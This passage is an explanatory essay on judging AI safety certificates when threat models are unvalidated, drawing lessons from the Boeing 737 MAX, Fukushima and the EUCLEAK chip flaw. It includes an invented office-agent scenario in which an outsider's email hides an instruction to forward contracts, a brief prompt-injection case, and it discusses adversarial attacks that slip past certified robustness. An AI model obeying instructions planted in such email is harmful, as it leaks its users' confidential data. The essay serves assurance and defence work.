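# Judging safety certificates for AI systems whose threat models have not been validated

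## What a safety certificate assumes about threats

A safety certificate is a statement by a named party that a system, a process or an organisation meets a stated safety claim or standard. The party may be an outside inspector or the maker itself. *Conformity assessment*, a web page of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification more narrowly, as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

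The MOT certificate is a familiar safety certificate in the United Kingdom, where most cars need one once they are a few years old. According to *The MOT certificate*, a page on Northern Ireland's government website, nidirect, it confirms that the vehicle met the minimum legal standards for road safety and the environment when it was tested. It does not mean that the vehicle will stay roadworthy until the certificate expires. The tester also does not take anything apart. A car's brakes may therefore no longer work even though its certificate is accurate.

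Assurance is justified confidence in a safety claim, and also the work that produces this confidence. The glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that assurance is relative to specific claims. For example, a householder who presses the test button on a smoke alarm and hears it sound has good grounds to believe that the battery and the sounder work, but not that smoke from the kitchen would reach the alarm in the hall. If the test makes her confident that the alarm would warn her of a kitchen fire, part of that confidence is false assurance. A certificate creates false assurance when it produces confidence that its evidence does not justify, which can happen without anyone lying.

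A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, by which paths, and how likely that is. Someone who buys an expensive lock for the front door is using one, probably without noticing. They assume that burglars exist, come through the front door, and come often enough to justify the money. The term usually implies an enemy. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling in which an adversary intends the harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this focus on adversaries makes threat modelling a poor tool for finding the harms that an AI system itself causes. Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from its environment, from safety, which protects the environment from the system. Khlaaf also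 defines a hazard as any condition that can result in harm, and treats a threat as just one type of hazard.

The distinction between deliberate threats and accidents is a good one, but AI safety researchers already use "threat" more broadly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that "threat model" in AI safety writing seems to mean roughly what safety engineers call a hazardous event, which is any event that can cause harm. This broader sense, which includes accidents, is more useful for judging certificates because intent makes little difference to the people a system harms.

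Engineers find out what belongs in a threat model by doing a hazard analysis, a search for the circumstances in which a system could cause harm. Parents do a rough one when they get down on the floor to look for sockets, cords and table corners before their baby starts to crawl.

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a village committee wants to hold a bonfire. It writes to the council that the fire will be well away from the nearest roof, that nobody will light it in a strong wind and that volunteers with hoses will stand by, and it attaches a map and a rota. The letter and its attachments are a small safety case, and the council's permit is the certificate. If the committee copied last year's letter and the council signed without reading it, both would be practising what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety",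 a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps an argument instead of testing it.

### Verification and validation

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers of critical systems, such as flight controls, develop a safety argument. The engineers first describe the environment, which for an autopilot includes the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the ways sensors fail. They then state what the system should do in that environment. Next, they carry out a hazard analysis, looking for combinations of the environment and the system's intended function that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. They use these hazards to derive safety requirements, which constrain the system's behaviour and set acceptable failure rates.

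The engineers then validate the requirements, which means checking that the stated requirements and assumptions fit the real world, and in particular that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate all the hazards. They often have to return to the first step as a result. For example, if they add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, they have to consider what happens when it fails. Once the requirements settle, the engineers specify how the overall system will work, build it, and verify it, which means checking that the finished system meets its stated requirements. An assurance case, the general form of a safety case, links all these steps.

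Verification checks a product against its written requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements suit the real world. Validation is the much larger task because it must consider conditions the document leaves out. Suppose a rule says that a garden pool must have a fence 1.2 metres high with a latching gate. An inspector measures the whole fence, tries the latch and passes the pool. A toddler then climbs over the fence using a garden chair that stands against it. The inspector's checks were correct, but the pool was still dangerous because whoever wrote the rule did not think of furniture. Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis and requirements validation among the hardest and most failure-prone parts of the whole process. They also read the aviation record as showing that the failures of modern aircraft arise in validation.

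Researchers who advocate "guaranteed safe" AI want quantitative guarantees from three components: a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this ambitious proposal but object that it explicitly covers only three of their eight steps. Those three don't include hazard analysis or requirements validation, though Bloomfield and Rushby allow that the proposal may include these implicitly. A proof that a system meets its specification is valuable if the specification is right, but the proof can't establish that it is.

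Machine learning already has certificates with exactly this weakness. An attacker can often make an image classifier change its answer by altering the image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers have answered with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee of the form

$$\|x - x'\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x')$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ an altered one and $F$ the classifier's answer, and the left-hand side measures the total change in the image's pixel values. As long as that change stays within $\varepsilon$, the answer stays the same, whatever method the attacker uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the practical value of such guarantees, point out that they are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the image. Rotation changes many pixel values at once, so the total change easily exceeds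 $\varepsilon$ even though the picture looks much the same to a person.

A second, arguably worse problem is that the formula guarantees only a constant answer, which may be wrong. If an attacker has already tampered with the image, the classifier can issue a certificate for the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a useless classifier that earns a certificate everywhere because it returns the same class with the same score of 0.75 for every input. They worry that deployers who see the word "certified" will decide that no other security measures are necessary.

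The problem extends beyond images. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for high-risk AI, concedes that if a parameter is badly defined, a certificate could show compliance with a flawed metric rather than safety in operation.

### What a threat model has to survive

A threat model is validated when people have checked whether it misses any threats, whether its paths to harm are correct and whether its likelihoods are accurate. These three checks follow a definition of risk that Touzet and colleagues take from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 work, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The check on paths covers consequences, because an account of how harm comes about has to include how much harm results.

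The owner of the expensive front-door lock could be wrong in any of these ways. There may be an open back window (a missing threat). Burglars may use the front door but kick in the frame, so that the quality of the lock hardly matters (a false path). Or the owner may have misjudged whether the street has one burglary in fifty years or one a week.

For AI, the test for missing threats has the least agreed method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, not even in cybersecurity, where good catalogues of attacks exist. Risk modelers have to pick a narrow subset of what could go wrong with an advanced AI system. If that subset leaves out much of the danger, the total risk estimate is too low. The workshop's discussion suggested that many current methods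 in effect give a lower bound on risk, whereas the reader of a certificate wants an upper bound.

At least one AI company has promised to pass this test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's safety framework, its published rules on dangerous capabilities, in which it undertakes to make a "compelling case" that no threat model it fails to evaluate represents a substantial amount of risk. The company lists sensible sources for its choice of capabilities (commissioned research, talks with experts, forecasters, other firms), but consulting them is weak evidence that it has missed no threats. The assessment scored outside validation of risk models at 50%, partly because the company wrote only that it "expects" independent validation of its threat modelling, and was discussing its security standards when it did so.

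Testing the paths means checking that each step can happen and leads to the next. The common mistake is to test only capability. Jackson and colleagues argue that a high score on a test of hacking skill is a source of risk, but not yet a risk. Whether that skill leads to damage also depends on the attacker's motives, the target's defences and many other circumstances. A threat model that leaves out these factors can overstate the danger as easily as understate it.

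Estimates of likelihood can be tested when there is a record of past outcomes. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with AI, where the catastrophes in question have not happened. They argue that nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, but the purpose of the model is to avoid those outcomes.

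Some errors in the numbers are visible without any record, though. Most current models of attacks treat the steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. If an attack has three independent steps, each with an invented 1 in 10 chance of success, it succeeds 1 time in 1,000. But if a system that manages the first step nearly always manages the other two, the figure is close to 1 in 10. Even careful estimates for the listed threats don't cover threats missing from the list.

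### Why AI systems often lack a validated threat model

The first obstacle is general-purpose use. Developers train a foundation model once and then build it into many different products, so engineers have no single environment to describe. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the people who build the applications must do the early steps, up to and including validating the requirements. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where an authority approves a particular aircraft design and nobody certifies vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, which is a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Under this approach, a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather does not count as safe in a city in snow. Specifying the conditions makes the problem smaller, but it also means that a certificate for a bare model,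 with no stated use, has very little to validate.

Few accidents have been recorded, and the records lack detail. Near misses often go undocumented, according to Jackson and colleagues, and many incident reports leave out which AI tools or abilities played a part. The usual trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record an AI system's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. As attackers make AI part of their ordinary work, it also gets harder to find out what they would have achieved without it.

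Even a good record would soon be out of date, because a new AI model can do things that its predecessor of a few months earlier could not. Old flood data, by contrast, stays useful because rivers change slowly. Most risk models consider only one likely attack against one assumed defence, while real attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other.

People understand little about how a learned model works internally. An engineer who knows how a pump works can reason about how it will fail in untried conditions. Touzet and colleagues describe current AI models as "grown" from data and computing power, so that developers have no complete blueprint of the internal logic to reason from. Developers are left to test the model from the outside, with random trials or with red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby say such methods provide very low confidence.

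Feakins and colleagues still consider the older engineering methods relevant. They object that AI developers tend to argue for safety at the end, based on a failure to find problems at deployment. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test flights succeeded.

### An invented example: the office agent

An invented office agent, built on a language model, reads email, edits documents and carries out tasks in a company's systems when an employee asks. It has a safety certificate for the claim that it takes a serious unauthorised action, such as sending a confidential contract to the wrong firm, less than once per 10,000 tasks. The evidence is 30,000 test tasks with no failures. All figures about the agent are also invented.

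The threat model covers mistaken instructions from authorised users, such as an employee naming the wrong recipient or telling the agent to clear out a folder that colleagues still need. It leaves out hostile outsiders, even though the agent reads incoming email, which anyone can send. An outsider could write what looks like an invoice query and include an instruction to forward the latest contracts, and the agent might treat that instruction as a request from its own user.

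The testers built their tasks from the threat model, so none of the 30,000 contained such a message. Another 30,000 of the same kind would add evidence about careless employees but not about outsiders. The rest of the threat model also needs testing. For example, it may assume that an employee who gives a wrong instruction will notice and cancel it before the agent acts. That is a claim about a path to harm, and it could be false. And if the threat model assumes experienced staff but the company has just hired many temps, mistaken instructions will be more common in the office than they were in the tests.

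## How engineering fields validate threat models, and where they have failed

Engineers of aircraft, nuclear plants and security chips have had decades longer than AI developers to learn to find threats their own tests would miss. They have become good at it, but they have also certified systems whose threat models were badly wrong.

### The eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. The automatic doors of an imaginary commuter train can illustrate them.

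1. Describe the environment. For the doors, this means platforms, crowds, ice, sensors that stick, and passengers with pushchairs and long coats.
2. State the system requirements. The doors open at a platform and close before the train leaves. How they do it comes later.
3. Analyse the hazards. The doors might open between stations, or the train might leave while someone is caught in them.
4. Write the safety requirements. The train must not move until every door has shut, and no single fault may defeat this rule. In aviation, the worst failures must be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type.
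5. Validate the requirements. A door can shut completely on the strap of a coat, and then the train drags the passenger along. The rule about shut doors doesn't prevent this, so the engineers add another requirement and check again.
6. Write the specification, which sets out how the doors will work. Suppose the engineers choose a sensitive door edge and then realise that heavy rain could trigger it and strand the train in a tunnel. They report this new hazard to the systems engineers, who may reopen step 5.
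7. Build the doors and verify that they satisfy the safety requirements, by checking them beforehand, by monitoring them in service, or both.
8. Complete the assurance case, which argues that all this work justifies putting the train into service.

Most of the threat model comes from steps 1 and 3, and step 5 is the last chance to correct it before anyone builds anything.

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that modern aircraft fail in validation (step 5) and that failures of verification (step 7) have caused no accidents of such aircraft. Errors in step 5 may reflect problems in steps 1 to 4 or in the organisations involved. The industry's verification methods are fairly elementary. Engineers review code, analyse programs without running them, and run tests, but they use very little mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it.

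This is Bloomfield and Rushby's reading of the accident record, and their paper gives no list of accidents to check it against. Part of the claim follows from the definitions. If an aircraft meets every requirement and its design still causes a crash, the requirements were wrong, which counts as a validation failure. The rest of the claim, that the aircraft did meet their requirements, is a substantial one about how well the industry checks its work. Accidents also rarely have a single cause. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, and Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for its first crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

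These doubts don't change the practical lesson for someone reading a certificate, which is that a large set of test results is mostly evidence about the step that aviation already does well.

### Why mature fields can trust their threat models

No procedure guarantees that somebody will think of a hazard like the coat strap. Engineers in mature fields trust their threat models largely because they have corrected them many times, usually after something went wrong.

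When an airliner crashes, investigators independent of the manufacturer and the airline use the flight recorders to reconstruct, second by second, what the aircraft did and how the pilots responded. Under international rules, the country where the aircraft was designed takes part in the investigation, wherever the crash happened. Investigators can then compare how the crash actually happened with the manufacturer's analysis of how one could happen.

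Crashes are too rare to supply all the evidence, so many countries require airlines, crews and manufacturers to report certain faults and near misses even when nobody was hurt. These reports help engineers find threats that nobody had listed, and supply the counts they need to estimate how likely threats are. If one airline finds a cracked bracket, others that fly the same type of aircraft can check theirs before anything breaks.

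Physical theory helps with conditions that nobody has experienced yet. An engineer can calculate the load at which a wing will break, then check the calculation by bending a real wing until it breaks. Theory can also rule out a threat. Bloomfield and Rushby say one could argue that a civil nuclear reactor is very unlikely to explode like an atomic bomb, but they consider it much stronger to point out that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. For conventional software, engineers can reason from the program itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, say that such software can be assured because engineers know exactly how it works.

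When an aircraft design changes little over long service, each flight adds to a safety record that still applies to newly built aircraft. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, puts the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. A threat model that left out a common cause of crashes would soon be contradicted by such a record, but one that left out a rare cause might not be for decades. A new feature has no service record, even on an old aircraft type.

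### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft dating from 1967, in March 2017 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The new model had larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing countered this with aerodynamic changes and software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had a sensor on each side that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

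In October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots brought it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes, until the pilots no longer fully countered MCAS and the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault. The two crashes killed 346 people.

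Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in both investigations, examined how Boeing arrived at this rating. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column and follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. These assumptions came from FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. AirlineRatings, an aviation website, reports that the guidance had pilots responding within three seconds and that the Lion Air crew took longer.

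Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but it moved the simulated stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading and letting it act. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The airline pilots therefore had to pick out, among several alarms, the stabiliser movement that the simulator pilots had faced on its own.

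The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with the two flights that crashed and the Lion Air flight immediately before the first crash, on which the same aircraft had the same fault. The crews reacted differently, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed. The earlier Lion Air crew survived. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told them which switches would cut power to the stabiliser. This suggests that some pilots would find the answer, but the hazard rating depended on practically every crew finding it at once. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the captain later reported the alerts but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

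Boeing's analysis of combined sensor failures covered only the worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives false readings. Boeing already considered that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. JATR found that this left the effects of a single faulty sensor unexamined. A fault in one sensor is more likely than simultaneous faults in two, and MCAS had made the single fault much more dangerous.

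During development, Boeing also extended MCAS from high speeds to low speeds. JATR found no safety analysis of the software beyond revision C of its requirements, although revision D added the low speeds and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case. It had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the pilots would restore the aircraft's balance each time. Both this conclusion and the hazard rating depended on assumptions about how quickly and how well pilots would respond.

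Boeing had identified the hazard but was wrong about how it would play out. Testing the paths from hazard to harm would have exposed the error. Boeing could have fed a false reading into a simulator, left all the alarms on and watched what ordinary airline crews did. JATR found that Boeing had instead carried over its assumptions about pilots from earlier programmes without formally validating them. The NTSB notes that a joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that methods for validating human responses to failures needed to improve.

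Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If so, the case is more worrying, because the false assumption was in the official guidance and other manufacturers could have relied on it too. The House committee concluded that the regulatory system itself was flawed. JATR's chair said more generally that regulations can't anticipate everything that might happen in a complex system, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe.

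The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and appointed independent experts to evaluate the redesign of MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The FAA's review of the aircraft's return to service (2021) lists the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Foreign regulators also became less willing to rely on the FAA's judgement. One of them decided to draw its own conclusions and reviewed the whole flight control system, according to its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*.

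New software fixes only one type of aircraft, so the NTSB also made recommendations to the FAA about other US-certified airliners. Where manufacturers had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, the NTSB wanted them to consider every alert the pilots might face. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and to make them part of certification. In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA.

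### Fukushima Daiichi

Nuclear engineers use the term "design basis" for the worst conditions that a plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby give the largest credible tsunami as an example. No one can analyse every possible wave, but a plant that survives the largest credible one should survive all the smaller ones too. This reasoning depends on which waves engineers consider credible.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast in the 1960s and 1970s. It originally designed the plant for a tsunami as high as the one that crossed the ocean from Chile in 1960, and later raised the design height twice.

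| Basis for the tsunami height | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Original design | 3.1 m |
| TEPCO's reassessment of 2002 | 5.7 m |
| TEPCO's reassessment of 2009 | 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation of 2008, not adopted | up to 15.7 m |
| Tsunami of 11 March 2011 | about 14 to 15 m |

The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was about 10 metres above sea level, which left almost 4 metres to spare according to the official figures. The wave was more than twice as high as the latest official figure and more than four times as high as the original one. An earthquake had already cut off outside power. The water then flooded backup generators and electrical equipment on the lower floors, so reactors 1 to 4 lost the use of their generators together, and the fuel in three of them melted.

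The designers of the Fukushima plant knew about tsunamis and knew that seawater damages electrical equipment, but TEPCO and its regulators misjudged the likelihood of a large wave. They treated a wave above the design height as too improbable to build for, and a test of that estimate would have exposed the mistake. A few decades of local measurements are very weak evidence about a wave that may come once in many centuries. But geologists had found sand further up the coast that a great tsunami had carried far inland in 869. The 2008 trial calculation, which assumed a large earthquake off Fukushima, produced a wave height very close to the real one. TEPCO considered the assumption uncertain and asked for further study instead of building defences.

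Even modest doubt about the tsunami's height should have carried a lot of weight, because the damage increased so sharply just beyond the design basis. A 9-metre tsunami would have left the reactor buildings largely dry, while at 14 metres almost every safeguard failed at once. Still, engineers can't build for every alarming estimate, and it is easy in hindsight to pick out the one that came true. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to events within the design basis from resilience to events beyond it. They include in the second group known threats that people regard as incredible or ignore for some other reason, a description that fits the 2011 tsunami well.

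Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and in 2013 it began requiring existing plants to meet new standards for earthquakes and tsunamis and to prepare for accidents worse than the design basis. US regulators ordered plants to keep portable equipment ready to cool the fuel if a whole site loses power. Portable pumps are an especially useful precaution because they can help even if the predicted flood height was wrong or something other than flooding cut the power.

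### EUCLEAK

Attackers look for the weakest part of a defense, unlike natural hazards such as tsunamis, so security engineers have to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Secure elements are small chips that keep secret keys in products such as electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and USB login keys. Companies submit them for evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. In 2024 NinjaLab, a security research company, published a flaw called EUCLEAK in the cryptographic library of Infineon, one of the largest makers of these chips. By NinjaLab's account, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the scheme's highest level. An attacker with a few minutes of physical access to an affected login key can obtain its secret and copy the key.

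Eighty evaluations sounds like overwhelming evidence. Suppose each one had a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others. The chance that all 80 would miss it is

$$0.95^{80} \approx 0.017$$

or less than 2 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows that either the chance per evaluation was very small or the evaluations were far from independent. Both are plausible. Evaluators share training and methods, and an evaluation of a new product can build on an existing certificate for one of its parts. If they all look in the same places, the eightieth evaluation adds little to the first.

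Common Criteria documents list the threats that a product should resist. For chips of this kind, they normally include an attacker who has the chip in hand, so the list covered the threat in broad terms but omitted this particular way in. Of the three tests, the search for missing threats would have exposed the fault. NinjaLab's researcher found it by working out how the library operated.

One could also call EUCLEAK a failure of verification, because the requirement that the secret stay inside the chip was correct but the chip did not meet it. Bloomfield and Rushby's claim about validation concerns aircraft, and this case is a good reason not to extend it to security. A requirement to keep a secret is easy to write, but checking that a chip meets it means considering everything a clever opponent might try.

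The flaw is less alarming in practice than the number of evaluations that missed it suggests. NinjaLab notes that an attacker needs the device itself, expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill. It advises that logging in with an affected key is still safer than logging in without one, because the main purpose of these keys is to stop phishing. The keys still do that, although their certificates gave false assurance that they would resist a skilled thief.

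Yubico, which makes the affected YubiKey 5 login keys, had switched to its own library in May 2024. Infineon wrote a patch, but to NinjaLab's knowledge it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when NinjaLab published its findings. So for a time, the only certified version was the one with the known flaw. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security apparently had the flaw too and needed recertification with updated software. These fixes don't make evaluators any more likely to find a different kind of flaw.

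### Which of these supports AI has

A known path to harm is easier to investigate in AI than in aviation, provided that the developer kept the logs and lets outsiders see them. Developers can log everything that goes into a model and everything that comes out. They can often run the same model on the same input again, whereas crash investigators can't repeat the flight of a lost aircraft. Developers can also easily try thousands of variations on a failure.

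AI has no international system of accident investigation comparable to aviation's, in which investigators have legal powers and publish their findings. The European Union and California now require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents, but these requirements are too recent to have produced anything close to the airlines' record.

AI has few of the other supports, because developers can't yet reason reliably from a model's inner workings and soon replace the model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the model as an untrusted black box that other components have to check. On the 737 MAX, two revisions to the requirements for one piece of software made the safety analysis out of date. An AI developer who replaces the whole model has much less reason to carry over the old analysis.

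The most useful practice AI certifiers can adopt immediately is aviation's choice of what to certify. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. It approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft for a specific kind of operation because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, hazards lie in the environment. Engineers still expect good general quality from software, as they do from the metal in a wing. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance stays at this general level. In their 2025 paper, they urge regulators to look at the deployed system and its use, not only at the model.

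This works best where an AI system has a specific purpose, such as planning deliveries. Its engineers can then identify the harms, estimate their size and work out how dependable the system must be. It works less well for a general chatbot that might help someone make a weapon. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such a danger comes from what the system can do, even when nothing malfunctions. Somebody has to assess the model itself for that ability, whatever products other companies build with it.

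The two kinds of assessment could fit together as they do in aviation. An aircraft engine has its own certificate, with stated operating limits, but that certificate doesn't establish that an aircraft using the engine is safe. A certificate for a language model could similarly support the safety case for the office agent. The company would still need to assess the agent as installed, with its access to the contracts folder and an inbox that any stranger can write to.

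## Working out what a certificate claims

A company considering buying the office agent will probably first see its certificate as a badge on the seller's website, with words such as "independently certified safe". If the agent later sends a contract to the wrong firm, the seller can reply that the certificate never covered that. So the buyer needs to work out what the issuer is claiming before assessing the evidence.

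### Writing the claim as one sentence

The simplest way is to write out the whole claim as a single sentence of this form:

> Based on [evidence], [issuer] states that [system and version], when used for [use], will not cause [harm] through [threats covered] before [expiry date], as long as [assumptions] hold.

1. Collect the certificate and every document it refers to, such as test reports, annexes and user instructions.
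2. Fill in each part of the sentence in the issuer's own words.
3. Where the documents contain nothing, write "not stated". Don't work out what the issuer must have meant, because a sensible guess hides the gap.
4. Ask the issuer about each gap, and fill it only with a written answer.
5. Describe an event that would prove the finished sentence false. If no event would, the sentence doesn't contain a safety claim yet.

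Identifying the system takes more than naming the model. Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025), in *AI Security Assurance*, call what the evaluators examine the "target of evaluation". For an AI system, they include the model, the data pipelines, the interfaces, the environment it runs in and the controls around it. They have yet to test their framework in practice, but the list is a useful reminder that the seller can change a system a great deal without touching the model, for example by giving the office agent access to the payroll.

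The harm is harder to write down well. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, consider how outside inspectors could approve AI safety components in machinery. They ask for "precise claims", which turn a safety requirement into something measurable about the model, and admit that this is very difficult. The danger is that the certificate ends up describing the measurement instead of the harm. Suppose a camera has to stop a machine when a person comes near. Its maker could truthfully claim that it detects people in 99 per cent of video frames, but that figure doesn't distinguish single missed frames, which hardly matter if the next frame catches the person, from several in a row, when someone could lose an arm. Locherer and colleagues suggest counting consecutive misses, and give five as an example of a limit.

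A buyer also needs to convert a certified rate into the number of incidents it allows at their own volume of use. If a certificate claims less than one serious incident per 10,000 tasks, a firm that gives the agent 2,000 tasks a day could have almost one every five days without contradicting the certificate.

The sentence that states a certificate's claim should list threats and assumptions separately, because an issuer can avoid covering an awkward threat by assuming it won't occur. For example, instead of certifying that a system resists hostile email, an issuer could certify that it is "safe as long as nobody sends hostile email", which is true of almost any system. The assumptions are also the part the buyer is best placed to check, since they mostly concern the buyer's own staff and premises, which the issuer may never have seen.

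At this stage, it is enough to record what kind of evidence there is, how much there is, who produced it and which version they tested. The certificate may need to expire on certain events as well as on a date. A date suits brakes, which wear out gradually, but software doesn't wear out and can change suddenly if the seller replaces the model. A good certificate would therefore lapse on a fixed date, on a change of model or permissions, or when a monitored figure, such as the number of consecutive missed frames, passes its limit.

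### The office agent's claim

The next table applies the procedure to the office agent, with some further invented details.

| Part | On the certificate | In the threat model and test records |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The office agent | Version 2.1, with access to email, documents and company systems |
| Use | Not stated | Tasks that employees request |
| Harm | A serious unauthorised action, less than once per 10,000 tasks | The same, with no definition of "serious" |
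| Threats covered | Not stated | Mistaken instructions from authorised users |
| Assumptions | Not stated | Staff are experienced, and they cancel a wrong instruction before the agent acts |
| Evidence | 30,000 test tasks, no failures | Testers built the tasks from the threat model |
| Expiry date | Not stated | Not stated |

In full, the issuer claims that version 2.1 of the office agent, when used for tasks that employees request, will take a serious unauthorised action less than once per 10,000 tasks as a result of mistaken instructions from authorised users. This assumes that staff are experienced and cancel wrong instructions in time. The issuer bases the claim on 30,000 test tasks without a failure, but does not define "serious" or say when the claim expires.

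Someone who has read only the certificate will probably add the words "for any reason" in their head without noticing. The full sentence prevents that. A buyer whose inbox receives email from strangers can see without any statistics that the claim doesn't cover them.

A more serious problem appears at the fifth step. The certificate assumes that staff always cancel a wrong instruction before the agent acts. If they do, mistaken instructions can do hardly any harm, however badly the agent behaves, so the assumption guarantees most of the claim. Almost the only way the claim could still be false is if the agent carried on after a cancellation. The buyer should ask the issuer to drop this assumption and give the failure rate for mistaken instructions that nobody cancels.

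### What the main kinds of certificate attest

Few sellers will have a certificate written specially for an office agent. More often they hold one of a few standard kinds, which treat threat models very differently. An issuer can *adopt* a threat model, relying on somebody else's without setting it out. It can *state* one, so that readers can look up the threats, or *check* one by testing whether it fits the real world.

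The table includes two kinds of assessment under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In one, the maker assesses its own system. In the other, the assessor is a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for such work.

| Certificate | What the issuer attests | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation manages its AI work in a way that meets the standard | Adopts the organisation's own. Auditors check the process that produced it |
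| Common Criteria | One version of a product meets its stated security requirements | States threats and assumptions. Evaluators check the product against them, but not whether the list fits the buyer's situation |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | The maker's system meets the Act's requirements | The maker states it in technical documents and is the only one to check it |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The maker's quality management and technical documents meet the Act's requirements | The maker states it, and the notified body has the means to check it |
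| Mathematical robustness certificate | One input keeps its label under every change below a given size | States a single threat exactly. Nobody checks whether attackers will keep to it |

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls and review the results. Outside auditors can certify that the organisation does this. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those auditors, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

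The company sets its own criteria for risk, and the auditors check that it has a working process. A company can pass this check even if its process overlooks a risk. Two companies could sell nearly identical office agents and both hold the certificate, even if only one had considered hostile email.

The certificate's claim is about an organisation, not a particular system, and it specifies no harm. The certificate still has some value, because a company that keeps a list of risks and has somebody in charge of it is more likely to add hostile email to the list once a customer points it out. The buyer should also read the scope printed on the certificate, which may cover only one department or one group of products.

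### Common Criteria

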